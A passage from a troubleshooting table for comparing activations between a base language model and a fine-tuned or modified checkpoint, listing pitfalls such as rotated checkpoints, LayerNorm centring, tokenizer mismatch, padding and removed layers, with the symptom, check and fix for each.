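| Rotated checkpoint | Nearly the same behaviour, but large differences even in the embeddings | Compare dot products between token embeddings, and kurtosis | Use the unrotated checkpoint, or undo a rotation fitted to the embeddings |
| Centring in only one LayerNorm model | The difference has a large equal part in every coordinate | See whether each activation's entries add up to zero | Use the same loader, or subtract each activation's average in both models |
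| Gains applied twice | A lens gives strange tokens even at the last layer | Compare the last-layer logit lens with the model's predictions | Load the model without folding |
| Different tokens | Agreement drops abruptly partway through a text | Compare the lists of token numbers | Give both models the same token sequence |
| Markers the base model never learned | Large differences at and after template tokens | Repeat with plain words instead of markers | Report template positions separately and add a raw-text comparison |
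| Padding | Results depend on the other prompts in the batch | Run one prompt alone | Exclude dummy tokens and correct the positions |
| Very long activations | A few positions determine the average or fit | Repeat without the longest activations | Analyse them separately, or rescale all activations |
| Extensive or disruptive training | An old reader gets worse from one checkpoint to the next | Test it on the same text at every checkpoint | Retrain the reader, or fit a realignment map |
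| Separate pretraining | Raw activations barely agree at any layer | Compare large weight matrices, then embedding dot products | Find the real base model, or fit an affine map |
| Removed layers | Layers with the same number disagree after a certain depth | Compare each layer with several in the other model | Restore the original layer numbering |
| Information no longer readable | Old and newly trained readers both fail | Try nonlinear readers, other layers and other positions | Read it elsewhere if possible; realignment can't restore it |
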